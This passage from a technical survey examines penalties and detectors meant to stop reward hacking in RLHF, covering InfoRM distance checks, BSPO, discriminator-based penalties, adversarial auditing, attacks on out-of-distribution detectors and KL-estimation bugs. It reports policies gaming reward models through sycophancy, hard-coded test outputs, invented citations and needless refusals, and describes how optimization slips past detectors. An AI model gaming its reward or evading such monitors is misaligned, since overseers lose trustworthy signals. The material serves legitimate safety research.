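Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. Their test takes a batch of *M* inputs and flags it if

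$$\left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\,\right| > \epsilon$$

Here *H* is the average of −log *p* over the training data. The threshold ε comes from repeatedly drawing batches from held-out familiar data and recording how much their average −log *p* varied by chance.

This test caught several of the image sets that plain likelihood had missed, but its success on the same pair of image sets varied drastically with the type of generative model. It also reduces each input to a single number, which very different inputs can share. In the normal distribution above, the quantity between the bars for one input is half the difference between 3,072 and its squared distance from the centre. The all-zero point gives 1,536, so the test flags it. A point with one coordinate at 55.4 and the rest at 0 gives almost zero and passes, although that coordinate is 55 standard deviations from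 its mean.

A more accurate density model would not solve the problem either. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a density depends on how one chooses to write the inputs down. If an invertible function *f* turns each input *x* into *f(x)*, then in one dimension the new density is

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*. An input of 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and an input of 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so 0.1 looks more unusual. If someone records the same inputs as *x*², both have a density of 1, and neither a likelihood threshold nor the typicality test can tell them apart. If someone records them as *x*⁴, the density is 0.62 for the 0.9 input and 50 for the 0.1 input, so 0.9 looks more unusual.

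The argument covers continuous inputs. A piece of text has a probability instead of a density, and renumbering the tokens doesn't change that probability. But a reward model's internal features are continuous, so the argument applies to densities fitted to them. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector needs an explicit assumption about which differences matter.

### Distance among the human model's features

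It is natural to assume that the differences that matter are those the human model uses. A reward model computes its score from its internal features, a list of numbers much shorter than a full description of the input. The shorter length may itself help. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggests reducing the dimension of image data as a hedge against misleading likelihoods.

A common way to measure how unusual a list of features *s* is, relative to a set of familiar inputs, is the Mahalanobis distance:

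$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

The vector μ holds each feature's average over the familiar inputs. The matrix Σ holds the features' variances and covariances, so the distance accounts for which features normally rise and fall together.

Suppose the reward model has just two features, one that tracks an answer's length and one that tracks how much detail it contains. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in familiar answers their correlation is 0.9. Then

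$$D^2 = \frac{s_1^2 - 1.8\,s_1 s_2 + s_2^2}{0.19}$$

| Answer | Features | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Share of familiar answers further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and detailed | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 | 12% |
| Long with little detail | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8.94 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The two answers are the same ordinary distance from the average, and neither feature has an extreme value on its own. Only the second row's combination of values is unusual. The last column assumes the features follow a normal distribution, so *D*² follows a chi-squared distribution, which is unrelated to the chi-squared penalty on policies. With two features, the share of familiar answers further out is *e* to the power −*D*²/2.

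We also have reason to expect larger errors at larger distances. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the features. If length and detail nearly always rise together in the comparisons, the data determine their combined effect quite well but hardly determine how the model should score length without detail. The possible error in the score then grows in proportion to the distance. If the data leave room for an error of 0.1 points per unit of distance, the score could be off by 0.2 points for the first answer and 0.9 for the second.

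### Compressing the features first

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that this distance works poorly on an ordinary reward model. The features were scattered, and outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. An ordinary model's features can record many things unrelated to quality, so an answer can be an outlier for a harmless reason.

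Training pushes their reward model, InfoRM, to discard such information. For each answer, InfoRM computes a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 features, draws a random value for each feature from the corresponding normal distribution, and predicts the score from these values. The training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for each feature. The penalty is the KL divergence between the feature's distribution and a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplied by a small weight.

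A feature that doesn't depend on the answer adds no penalty. A feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has a divergence of 2 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.2 at a weight of 0.1. That feature is worth using only if it improves the prediction of raters' choices by more than the penalty.

Miao and colleagues then collected answers from the policy before reinforcement learning and computed the mean and covariance of their features. With 128 normally distributed features, the squared distance of a familiar answer averages 128, and only 1% of familiar answers exceed about 168. The detector flags any answer beyond this 1% cutoff, and the researchers use the share of a policy's answers that are flagged to measure how badly it is hacking the reward. The true false-alarm rate may not be 1%, because they removed outlying reference answers to make the data look more normally distributed.

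The detector was tested on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it repeated itself heavily, refused a harmless request out of caution or went off topic. In every setting, hacked answers lay much further out than the rest, while the policy's normal answers overlapped with its answers from before training. Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not separate hacked answers from normal ones.

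These labels cover obvious failures. A fluent answer with a false claim fits none of GPT-4's three criteria, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would stand out. InfoRM's compression may even make such an answer harder to detect. If raters rarely checked citations, whether a citation was genuine did little to predict their choices, so training would have favored discarding that information. Genuine and invented citations would then have nearly the same features, and no distance computed from those features could separate them.

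The reference answers also stand in for the reward model's training data. Miao and colleagues proved that their penalty matches a cautious form of training based on the worst plausible reward weights, but the proof assumes that the answers in the training comparisons came from the same policy as the reference answers. In the experiments, the comparisons came from existing public datasets, so an answer could be close to the reference answers and still unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

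To turn the detector into a penalty, the training program reduces each answer's reward by the answer's distance times a constant. With 128 features and a constant of 0.1, a familiar answer loses about 1.1 points and an answer at a distance of 30 loses 3. The penalty does not depend on how improbable the wording is, so the policy can rewrite its answers completely as long as their features stay ordinary.

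GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with others trained on InfoRM's scores with either a KL penalty or no penalty. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the distance penalty won and lost; the rest were ties. The safety prompts come from a dataset about avoiding harmful answers.

| Starting model | Against KL, helpfulness prompts | Against KL, safety prompts | Against no penalty, helpfulness prompts | Against no penalty, safety prompts |
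|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0–13.0 | 30.0–24.2 | 28.2–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4–16.8 | 32.0–26.0 | 25.8–20.8 | 43.6–17.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7–15.9 | 33.3–27.2 | 31.5–19.4 | 42.0–20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2–17.0 | 31.6–27.5 | 31.5–28.1 | 34.8–19.6 |

On the safety prompts, policies trained without a penalty still learned some hacks. The distance penalty clearly helped, and the KL penalty helped almost as much. On the helpfulness prompts, InfoRM had already removed the obvious hacking, so the distance penalty had little to prevent and the KL penalty mostly limited improvement. Much of the distance penalty's advantage over the KL penalty therefore comes from limiting improvement less where the policy doesn't need a penalty.

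Part of the overall benefit came from a better reward model rather than from detecting outliers. InfoRM was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model on held-out comparisons from the training datasets, but 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench, which contains comparisons from other sources.

### Checking each token against the reward data

Dai and colleagues' method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), checks, without measuring distance, whether each token the policy writes could plausibly have come next in the answers used to train the reward model.

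To do this, they keep the part of the language model that predicts the next token, which developers normally remove when turning a language model into a reward model. They train the combined model to predict raters' choices and, with a small weight, to predict the tokens in the compared answers. It then outputs a score and a distribution *b* over next tokens. Adding the token-prediction task had almost no effect on the accuracy of the scores.

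The penalty acts on the policy's value estimates. Let *Q(s, a)* be the reward the policy can expect after adding token *a* to the text so far, *s*. Reinforcement learning usually updates this estimate from the reward for the current token and the expected value of the next one. BSPO makes an exception for unsupported tokens:

$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right] & \text{if } b(a|s) > 0 \\[4pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

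Here *s′* is the text with the new token added, γ is the discount factor, and *Q*_min is a lower bound on the values the policy could get. A high score for the finished answer can't make up for an unsupported token, because the score isn't used to compute that token's value.

The low value also lowers the values of earlier tokens. Suppose a supported token leads half the time to a good ending worth 2 points and half the time to an unsupported token, with *Q*_min at −15. The supported token's value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−15), or −6.5. If the policy learns to avoid the unsupported token, that value rises to 2. Dai and colleagues proved that once a policy uses only supported tokens, its values are the same as under ordinary training, and that the method converges to the best such policy.

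That makes BSPO much more permissive than a KL penalty inside the supported region. Suppose the reference policy and the reward data both give a token a probability of 0.1%, and training raises it to 90%. KL penalizes the log-ratio of 6.8 nats every time the policy uses the token, while BSPO applies no penalty.

A neural network never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers counted a token as unsupported if its predicted probability was below 0.0001. Thresholds down to 0.000001 also worked. The policy improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001, probably because the higher threshold rejected good tokens and the lower one allowed bad ones.

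In tests with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and three proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising under BSPO with all three proxies, while it eventually fell under most of the other methods. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose steadily only near the starting policy, at every penalty weight tested. BSPO continued to improve at KL distances where the KL-penalized policies had already begun to overoptimize. The published algorithm can also include a KL term, so developers can use both.

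In a separate experiment, they trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. After 158 training steps, GPT-4o preferred BSPO's answers to the starting model's 61.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for ordinary PPO. Taking the lowest score from several reward models gave 51.8%. This experiment did not include a KL penalty.

### How well does unfamiliarity predict error?

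Dai and colleagues also measured the link between unfamiliarity and error. They paired each answer that a policy generated during ordinary PPO training with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. They then checked whether the proxy and the gold model ranked the same answer higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Run | Agreement when every token was supported | Agreement when some token was unsupported |
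|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The gap appears in all three runs, so the token test does help predict errors, but it is weak evidence about any single answer. In the first run, the proxy had correctly ranked 58% of the pairs that the test flagged and was wrong about 24% of the pairs that passed. The test would catch about 64% of the proxy's errors if half the answers contained an unsupported token, but only about 16% if a tenth did.

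Novelty may not cause the whole gap. Unsupported tokens became more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to find answers that the proxy overrates. Late answers could therefore be more novel and less accurately judged even if novelty didn't cause the errors. Comparing supported and unsupported answers from the same training step would help separate the two effects.

Some mistakes pass because each token is ordinary even though the whole answer is not. In an invented citation, for example, the name, year and title can all consist of tokens that often appear in such places. An answer of 400 tokens with a probability of 0.1% each would pass at every token, although the complete answer has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰⁰. Although every sentence of a rambling answer can be normal, BSPO's answers stayed moderate in length in the experiments, while ordinary PPO's grew toward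 the maximum.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the token test is also weak on unfamiliar questions. Even if the raters saw only cooking questions, the test can accept a medical answer, because a language model already pretrained on a wide range of text easily predicts fluent medical prose.

A test that is weak on single answers can still help monitor a whole training run. A detector that flags 1% of familiar answers should flag about 10 in a batch of 1,000 familiar answers, and chance alone will almost never produce 30. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the flagged share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply when hacking began. Stopping at that point greatly improved a Llama2 policy trained on an ordinary reward model, and it outperformed a policy trained with a KL penalty. The rise shows only that the answers have changed, so someone still has to read a sample of the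 flagged ones to see whether they have become worse.

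## What happens when a trained discriminator supplies the penalty?

A trained discriminator can penalize a policy for reaching unfamiliar situations even when nobody can calculate how likely those situations are. But the discriminator is also learned and makes mistakes, which the policy can learn to exploit if developers freeze it. If they keep training it, the penalty keeps changing and can stop being informative. Two studies, one on live music and one on reward hacking in language models, kept the discriminator useful partly by limiting when it was trained.

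### Measuring distance with a classifier

An outcome penalty compares how often two policies reach each state. Developers usually have no formula for these frequencies, so they have to run both policies and record the states each one reaches. A classifier trained to tell the two sets of recordings apart can then be used to estimate the distance between the two distributions.

Let μ_π(*x*) and μ_ref(*x*) be how often the trained policy and the reference policy produce the behaviour *x*. The classifier receives equally many samples from each and outputs *c(x)*, the probability that *x* came from the trained policy. As in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), one can find the best classifier by treating each *x* separately. With the usual logistic loss, *x* contributes an expected loss proportional to

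$$-\mu_\pi(x)\log c(x) \;-\; \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\log(1-c(x))$$

The derivative is zero when μ_π/*c* equals μ_ref/(1 − *c*), so the best classifier satisfies

$$c(x)=\frac{\mu_\pi(x)}{\mu_\pi(x)+\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}=\log\frac{\mu_\pi(x)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

The log-odds on the left are therefore the log-ratio that KL divergence averages. Suppose an insulin controller's patient can be in only two states:

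| Blood sugar | Reference policy | Trained policy | Classifier's probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Unhealthy | 10% | 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.39 |

Averaging the log-odds over the trained policy's time gives a KL divergence of 0.31 nats. Averaging the odds and subtracting one gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.0.

The match is exact only for a perfect classifier. With limited data, a large network can memorize its samples and estimate a huge distance between two nearly identical policies. The network also has to extrapolate to states that neither set of recordings contains.

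### From imitation to a penalty

The idea comes from imitation learning. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a policy to copy an expert from recordings alone, with no reward function. It alternates between training a discriminator to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's and training the policy to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Ho and Ermon showed that, with the best possible discriminator, the policy minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure (how often it takes each action in each state) and the expert's, apart from an optional bonus for randomness. On a simulated humanoid, the method matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while ordinary supervised imitation never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, supervised imitation needed less data.

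For Ho and Ermon, the discriminator supplies the whole reward. Laidlaw and colleagues made it a penalty on a separate proxy reward. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and the reference policy, and record the same number of episodes from each.
2. Update the discriminator on both sets of recordings, so that its log-odds *d(s, a)* approximate the log-ratio.
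3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence by averaging *e^d* − 1 over the trained policy's behaviour.
4. Replace each proxy reward *R̃* with

$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}$$

5. Update the policy with PPO, using the adjusted rewards.

The formula in step 4 comes from the overall objective, which subtracts λ√χ². Spending slightly more time in a state raises χ² in proportion to twice that state's ratio, and taking the square root divides this by 2√χ². In the insulin example, a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy with a standard deviation of 1 give λ = 0.8. The penalty is then 0.5 points per step in the healthy state and 3.2 in the unhealthy one. For a KL penalty, step 4 subtracts λ*d* instead.

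Exponentiating the score magnifies its errors. If the log-odds are too high by 2, the penalty is 7.4 times too large. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore clipped the penalty to a fixed range and dropped the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Without clipping, numerical errors stopped training. Making the range ten times wider or narrower had little effect on the results. In the glucose simulator, the discriminator's output was close to the exact log-ratio.

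However, a clipped penalty stops growing with the ratio, so it loses chi-squared's protection against heavy-tailed errors. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty was capped at 0.1 points, or about 1.25 standard deviations of the proxy reward. An exploit that gains much more than that per step would outweigh the penalty, however unfamiliar the state.

### Frozen discriminators and moving ones

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained smaller language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its answers alone, using a discriminator's score as the reward. In one run, they trained the discriminator on answers from a fixed version of the smaller model and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the smaller model was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, which were not typical of GPT-5-Chat. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the model,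 training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The frozen discriminator failed in the same way as a frozen reward model, since it had never learned to give the new answers low scores. This evidence is mostly about length, so the co-trained discriminator could still be open to subtler exploits.

If the discriminator keeps training, the same answer earns a different reward from one update to the next. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The best discriminator then scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. Once the student gives each answer half the time, the gap is only 1.39, and it disappears when the student matches the teacher. Because the reward keeps changing, the policy is always learning from a slightly outdated signal.

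A discriminator can also become too accurate too early. Suppose it gives two of the policy's answers probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 of being genuine, and the first answer is somewhat more natural. Under a common form of the reward, −log(1 − *D*), where *D* is that probability, the answers earn about 0.001 and 0.0001 points, so the policy gets almost no information about which is better. In ORPO, the same overconfidence instead makes the penalty very large, because the odds that the answers came from the policy are about 1,000 and 10,000.

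Ye and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the student on the teacher's answers, so that the two were harder to tell apart. Skipping this step lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7, compared with the teacher's 51.7. Skipping the discriminator's preliminary training lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the score from ordinary supervised imitation.

A discriminator can also fail by relying on differences that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the assistant's reference answers all come from an old log that ends each answer with a blank line, and the policy's answers lack one. The discriminator can separate the two sets perfectly by checking for the blank line. The policy can then remove most of the penalty by adding one, without improving its answers. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how such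 correlations can draw a policy toward states that correspond to no meaningful behaviour.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) proposes a remedy for designers who have some idea which features are irrelevant. They collect expert and agent observations that differ only in those features, and train the discriminator to be unable to tell them apart. The opening frames of each episode often work, because the agent has done little of the task yet. For the assistant, developers could use the same answers with and without the blank line.

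Co-trained discriminators can also lose the ability to recognize old exploits. If the policy stops inventing citations and starts refusing questions, recent samples contain only refusals. The discriminator is then no longer trained on invented citations, and the policy may return to them. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, while still training the policy only on its new answers. Across two student models and three judges, this raised results by 1 to 2 percentage points over using current answers alone. The discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once, compared with six times when using only current answers.

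Using this method for a distance penalty would change what the discriminator measures. If half the batch came from past policies, the estimated ratio would compare the reference with a mixture of old and new policies. An exploit that the old policies never used would be half as common in that mixture as in the new policy's output, so its log-ratio would be 0.69 too low. The discriminator would therefore penalize new exploits less, although it would detect old ones more reliably.

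None of this guarantees that the discriminator gives good scores far from the data. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) therefore supplements the discriminator's reward with direct training on the actions a teacher model suggests in the states the student reaches.

### A live musical accompanist

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords under a melody while someone performs it. The model must choose each chord without knowing the next note. Learned models scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and policies trained on those scores tended to repeat a few safe chords.

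The researchers added a discriminator that compared the policy's chord sequences with those in a collection of songs, and used −log(1 − *D*) as an extra reward. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator once every five. After that, they updated it only when the extra reward had averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates, which corresponds to a *D* of about 63%, so the discriminator learned only when the policy was fooling it. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator was updated 40 times in the first 200 and 27 times after that.

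The table shows results on melodies from songs held out of training and on melodies from a separate collection. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Chords from | Harmony, held-out songs | Diversity, held-out songs | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
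| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity on held-out songs without reducing harmony. It also increased diversity when GRPO was used instead of PPO. Both reinforcement-learning rows include a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. The comparison therefore shows that the discriminator improved on a weak KL penalty, but not whether a heavier one would have worked.

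Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems: the supervised model, an earlier reinforcement-learning system called ReaLchords, and the new one. The new system had the highest average rating on all three questions, and it was rated significantly higher than ReaLchords for speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept returning to "the same two chords." The simulations are better evidence for the discriminator, though, because ReaLchords also had less varied training data and no bonus for randomness, and the musicians never tried the new system without its discriminator.

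Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and did not increase diversity. Both measures fell when the discriminator received the melody as well as the chords, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it had memorized particular melody-chord pairs. When they removed the hand-written rules from the reward but kept the discriminator, the policy began to produce sequences that weren't valid chord notation. A simple rule against invalid output fixed this.

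### Training one model to find exploits and another to recognize them

A discriminator trained to tell policy outputs from reference outputs penalizes every difference, good or bad. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train one to separate exploits from good answers. A language model called the Hacker is trained to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal features to estimate the probability *A* that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 log *A*, minus a KL penalty, so it gets the most reward from exploits that the Auditor misses.

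The Auditor's good examples are answers that raters preferred. Its bad examples come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. To select the bad ones, the researchers compare the features of the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt. A Hacker answer counts as a likely exploit if it scores higher than the preferred answer but its features differ from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's do.

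Beigi and colleagues stabilize the contest with a schedule much like the one for the music model and a buffer of 1,000 past exploits that were hard for the Auditor to detect. The final policy's rate of cheating on code was 18.4% with both precautions, 25.0% when they cut the buffer to 250, and 25.5% when they skipped the initial phase of regular updates.

In the second stage, they freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward *r* × *A*^γ, with γ at 2 or 3. The Auditor gave an average probability of 0.89 to good answers and 0.21 to exploits with similar scores. With γ = 2, an answer at the first average keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. (Scores have to be positive for this to work, because shrinking a negative score toward zero would reward the exploit.)

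The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy measures how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Cheating on code includes writing the expected test outputs directly into the program.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Code passing held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
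| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness and prevented most of the rise in sycophancy. The fourth row uses the same Hacker to repair the reward model, so the remaining gap suggests that the Auditor adds something beyond better training data.

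Exploits spread between tasks. When a Hacker was trained only on code, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for agreeing with users. In a Hacker trained on sycophancy, the rate of cheating on code rose from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Detection transferred less evenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or excessive length ranked a good answer above an exploit of the other kind 75 to 77% of the time. When the training or test task was code, the figure was only 55 to 62%, and guessing would give 50%. An Auditor trained on sycophancy still lowered cheating on code from 61.3% to 48.2%, but most of that drop may come from the KL penalty used in the same training run. In the main experiments, a KL penalty alone lowered the rate from 60.8% to 47.9% on Llama-2-7B. An Auditor trained on all three kinds of exploit lowered it to 21.4%, so developers seem to need examples of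 each distinct kind.

Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can safely stay frozen in the second stage because it has already faced a model trained to evade it. This earlier training protects against exploits resembling those the Hacker found. They acknowledge that the method can miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. If raters preferred false booking confirmations because they couldn't see the failed tool call, the Auditor would learn to treat them as good answers, unless a separate check removed them from its training examples.

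## Can a policy learn to get around the penalty itself?

A policy can get around a penalty by finding answers that the human model scores too highly and the penalty misses. Detectors with nearly perfect test results often do no better than chance once someone optimizes inputs to fool them. Training a policy on a detector's output also rewards inputs that fool it, though the search for them is usually less thorough.

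### Selecting for the detector's mistakes

Once a detector's score is part of the objective, an answer that the human model overrates scores well only if the detector also fails to flag it. Training therefore favors answers that both models get wrong.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of exploits, its misses are independent, and it never flags a good answer. Suppose also that every exploit outscores every good answer. An optimizer draws 1,000 candidate answers, drops the flagged ones and keeps the highest-scoring answer that remains.

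| Share of candidates that are exploits | Chance of returning an exploit, no detector | Chance of returning an exploit, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1% | Almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 1.0% |

The detector has the same effect as making exploits 100 times rarer. That is valuable, but searching 100 times as many candidates cancels the benefit. With 100,000 candidates, the chance in the last row is back to 63%. If every candidate is an exploit, about ten of the 1,000 will pass. To keep the chance of returning an exploit below 1% in that case, the detector could miss at most one exploit in 100,000.

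Every exploit that the optimizer returns is one the detector missed, even though the detector's catch rate was 99% in testing. A test on ordinary unfamiliar data measures how common the misses are but not how easily a search can find them. Reinforcement learning can also build on a miss, because an exploit that gets past the detector once makes similar answers more likely after the next update.

### What happens when researchers target the detector

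The longest record of attacks on detectors comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. All ten methods failed against attacks designed to evade them. Two of the detectors caught at least 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attack targeted only the classifier. When the attack targeted the classifier and the detector together, it succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more distortion.

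*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on detectors of unfamiliar images. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The familiar images were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the unfamiliar ones came from eight other collections. The researchers optimized the unfamiliar images to look familiar to the detector, changing each pixel by at most 8 parts in 255.

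| Detector | AUROC, ordinary unfamiliar images | AUROC, optimized unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, standard classifier | 0.995 | 0.495 |
| Highest class probability, standard classifier | 0.975 | 0.172 |
| Mahalanobis distance, classifier trained on attacks | 0.789 | 0.586 |
| The researchers' own detector, trained on attacks | 0.943 | 0.862 |

The detector in the first row uses the same distance that Miao and colleagues applied to reward-model features. It had the best ordinary score of the four, but it did worse under attack than the detector in the third row, which had the lowest ordinary score. Training on attacks helped a lot, but the best detector still lost accuracy, and its score under attack was 0.739 on a harder set of familiar images.

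Newer detectors have the same weakness. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) found that four standard detectors scored between 0.03 and 0.18 on CIFAR-10 under an attack of the same size. The paper's method adds random noise to 25 copies of each image, takes the median score, and favors familiar-looking images whose scores stay stable. Under attack, the best version reached 0.59 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.45 on CIFAR-100, which is below chance. The noise also makes detection less accurate on ordinary images. With one base detector, quadrupling the noise raised the score under attack from 0.19 to 0.54 but lowered the score on ordinary images from 0.91 to 0.85.

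An attacker can slightly adjust thousands of pixels in an image, while a language policy has to choose whole tokens. These results therefore show that an ordinary test score guarantees little, but they don't measure how often a language policy would evade a detector.

### When the KL estimate is wrong

A KL penalty needs no learned detector, but training programs can only estimate it. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that an estimate from a few samples can fall below zero by chance. Such errors average out, but errors caused by a mismatch between the policy and the process that generates its answers do not.

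Let *q* be the distribution that actually generated the answers. The average log-ratio over those answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

If *q* is the policy itself, the last term is zero and the average is the true KL divergence. Otherwise the policy can lower the estimate without limit by making the generated answers less probable under its own distribution.

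Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the documentation for its TRL training library, warns about generation settings that cause this. One is a minimum length, which makes the generator ignore the marker that ends an answer until the text is long enough. Suppose the minimum is 50 tokens. At each of those positions, the reference gives the end marker a probability of 1%, while the policy has learned to give it 99%. The generator ignores the marker, so the text comes out exactly as before. But every token it does choose now has about a hundredth of its former probability, for a log-ratio of −4.6. Over 50 tokens the estimate is −230 nats. With β at 0.1, the policy earns a bonus of 23 points without changing a word, although its true divergence from the reference is about 4.5 nats at each position. (The FAQ describes the shift in probability the other way round, but only this direction makes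 the estimate negative.)

Sampling only from the few most probable tokens can cause the same problem. Hugging Face says a policy can learn to exploit such a bug much more easily than it can learn to earn the reward as intended. It recommends sampling from the policy's full distribution with no minimum length, and checking that the measured KL stays between 0 and 10.

An estimate that can't go negative removes the bonus, but the training program can still use it incorrectly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, which gives the right gradient on average, with putting it directly into the training loss. In the second case the average gradient is

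$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. The penalty then appears in the code and the logs but has no consistent effect on the policy. In small experiments, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also tested the gradient of a common never-negative estimate. It pulled the policy toward the optimum for forward KL, which is a different policy from the one the developers intended.

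*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports one comparison in which the log-ratio estimate fell sharply below zero and training became unstable as the policy drifted without constraint. Developers can fix all these errors, and a KL reading that stays below zero is a clear sign that something is wrong.

### Very probable text with nothing in it

Some penalties reward likelihood alone, for example by deducting points for high perplexity. This may look like a KL penalty, but it lacks one term. Writing *H*(π) for the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more answers,

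$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right] + H(\pi)$$

A pure likelihood reward keeps the first term and drops the entropy. If the reward model scored all three answers in the earlier example equally, the best policy under a KL penalty would copy the reference, giving 70% vague answers, 29% clear ones and 1% with invented citations. Under a pure likelihood reward, the best policy would always give the vague answer.

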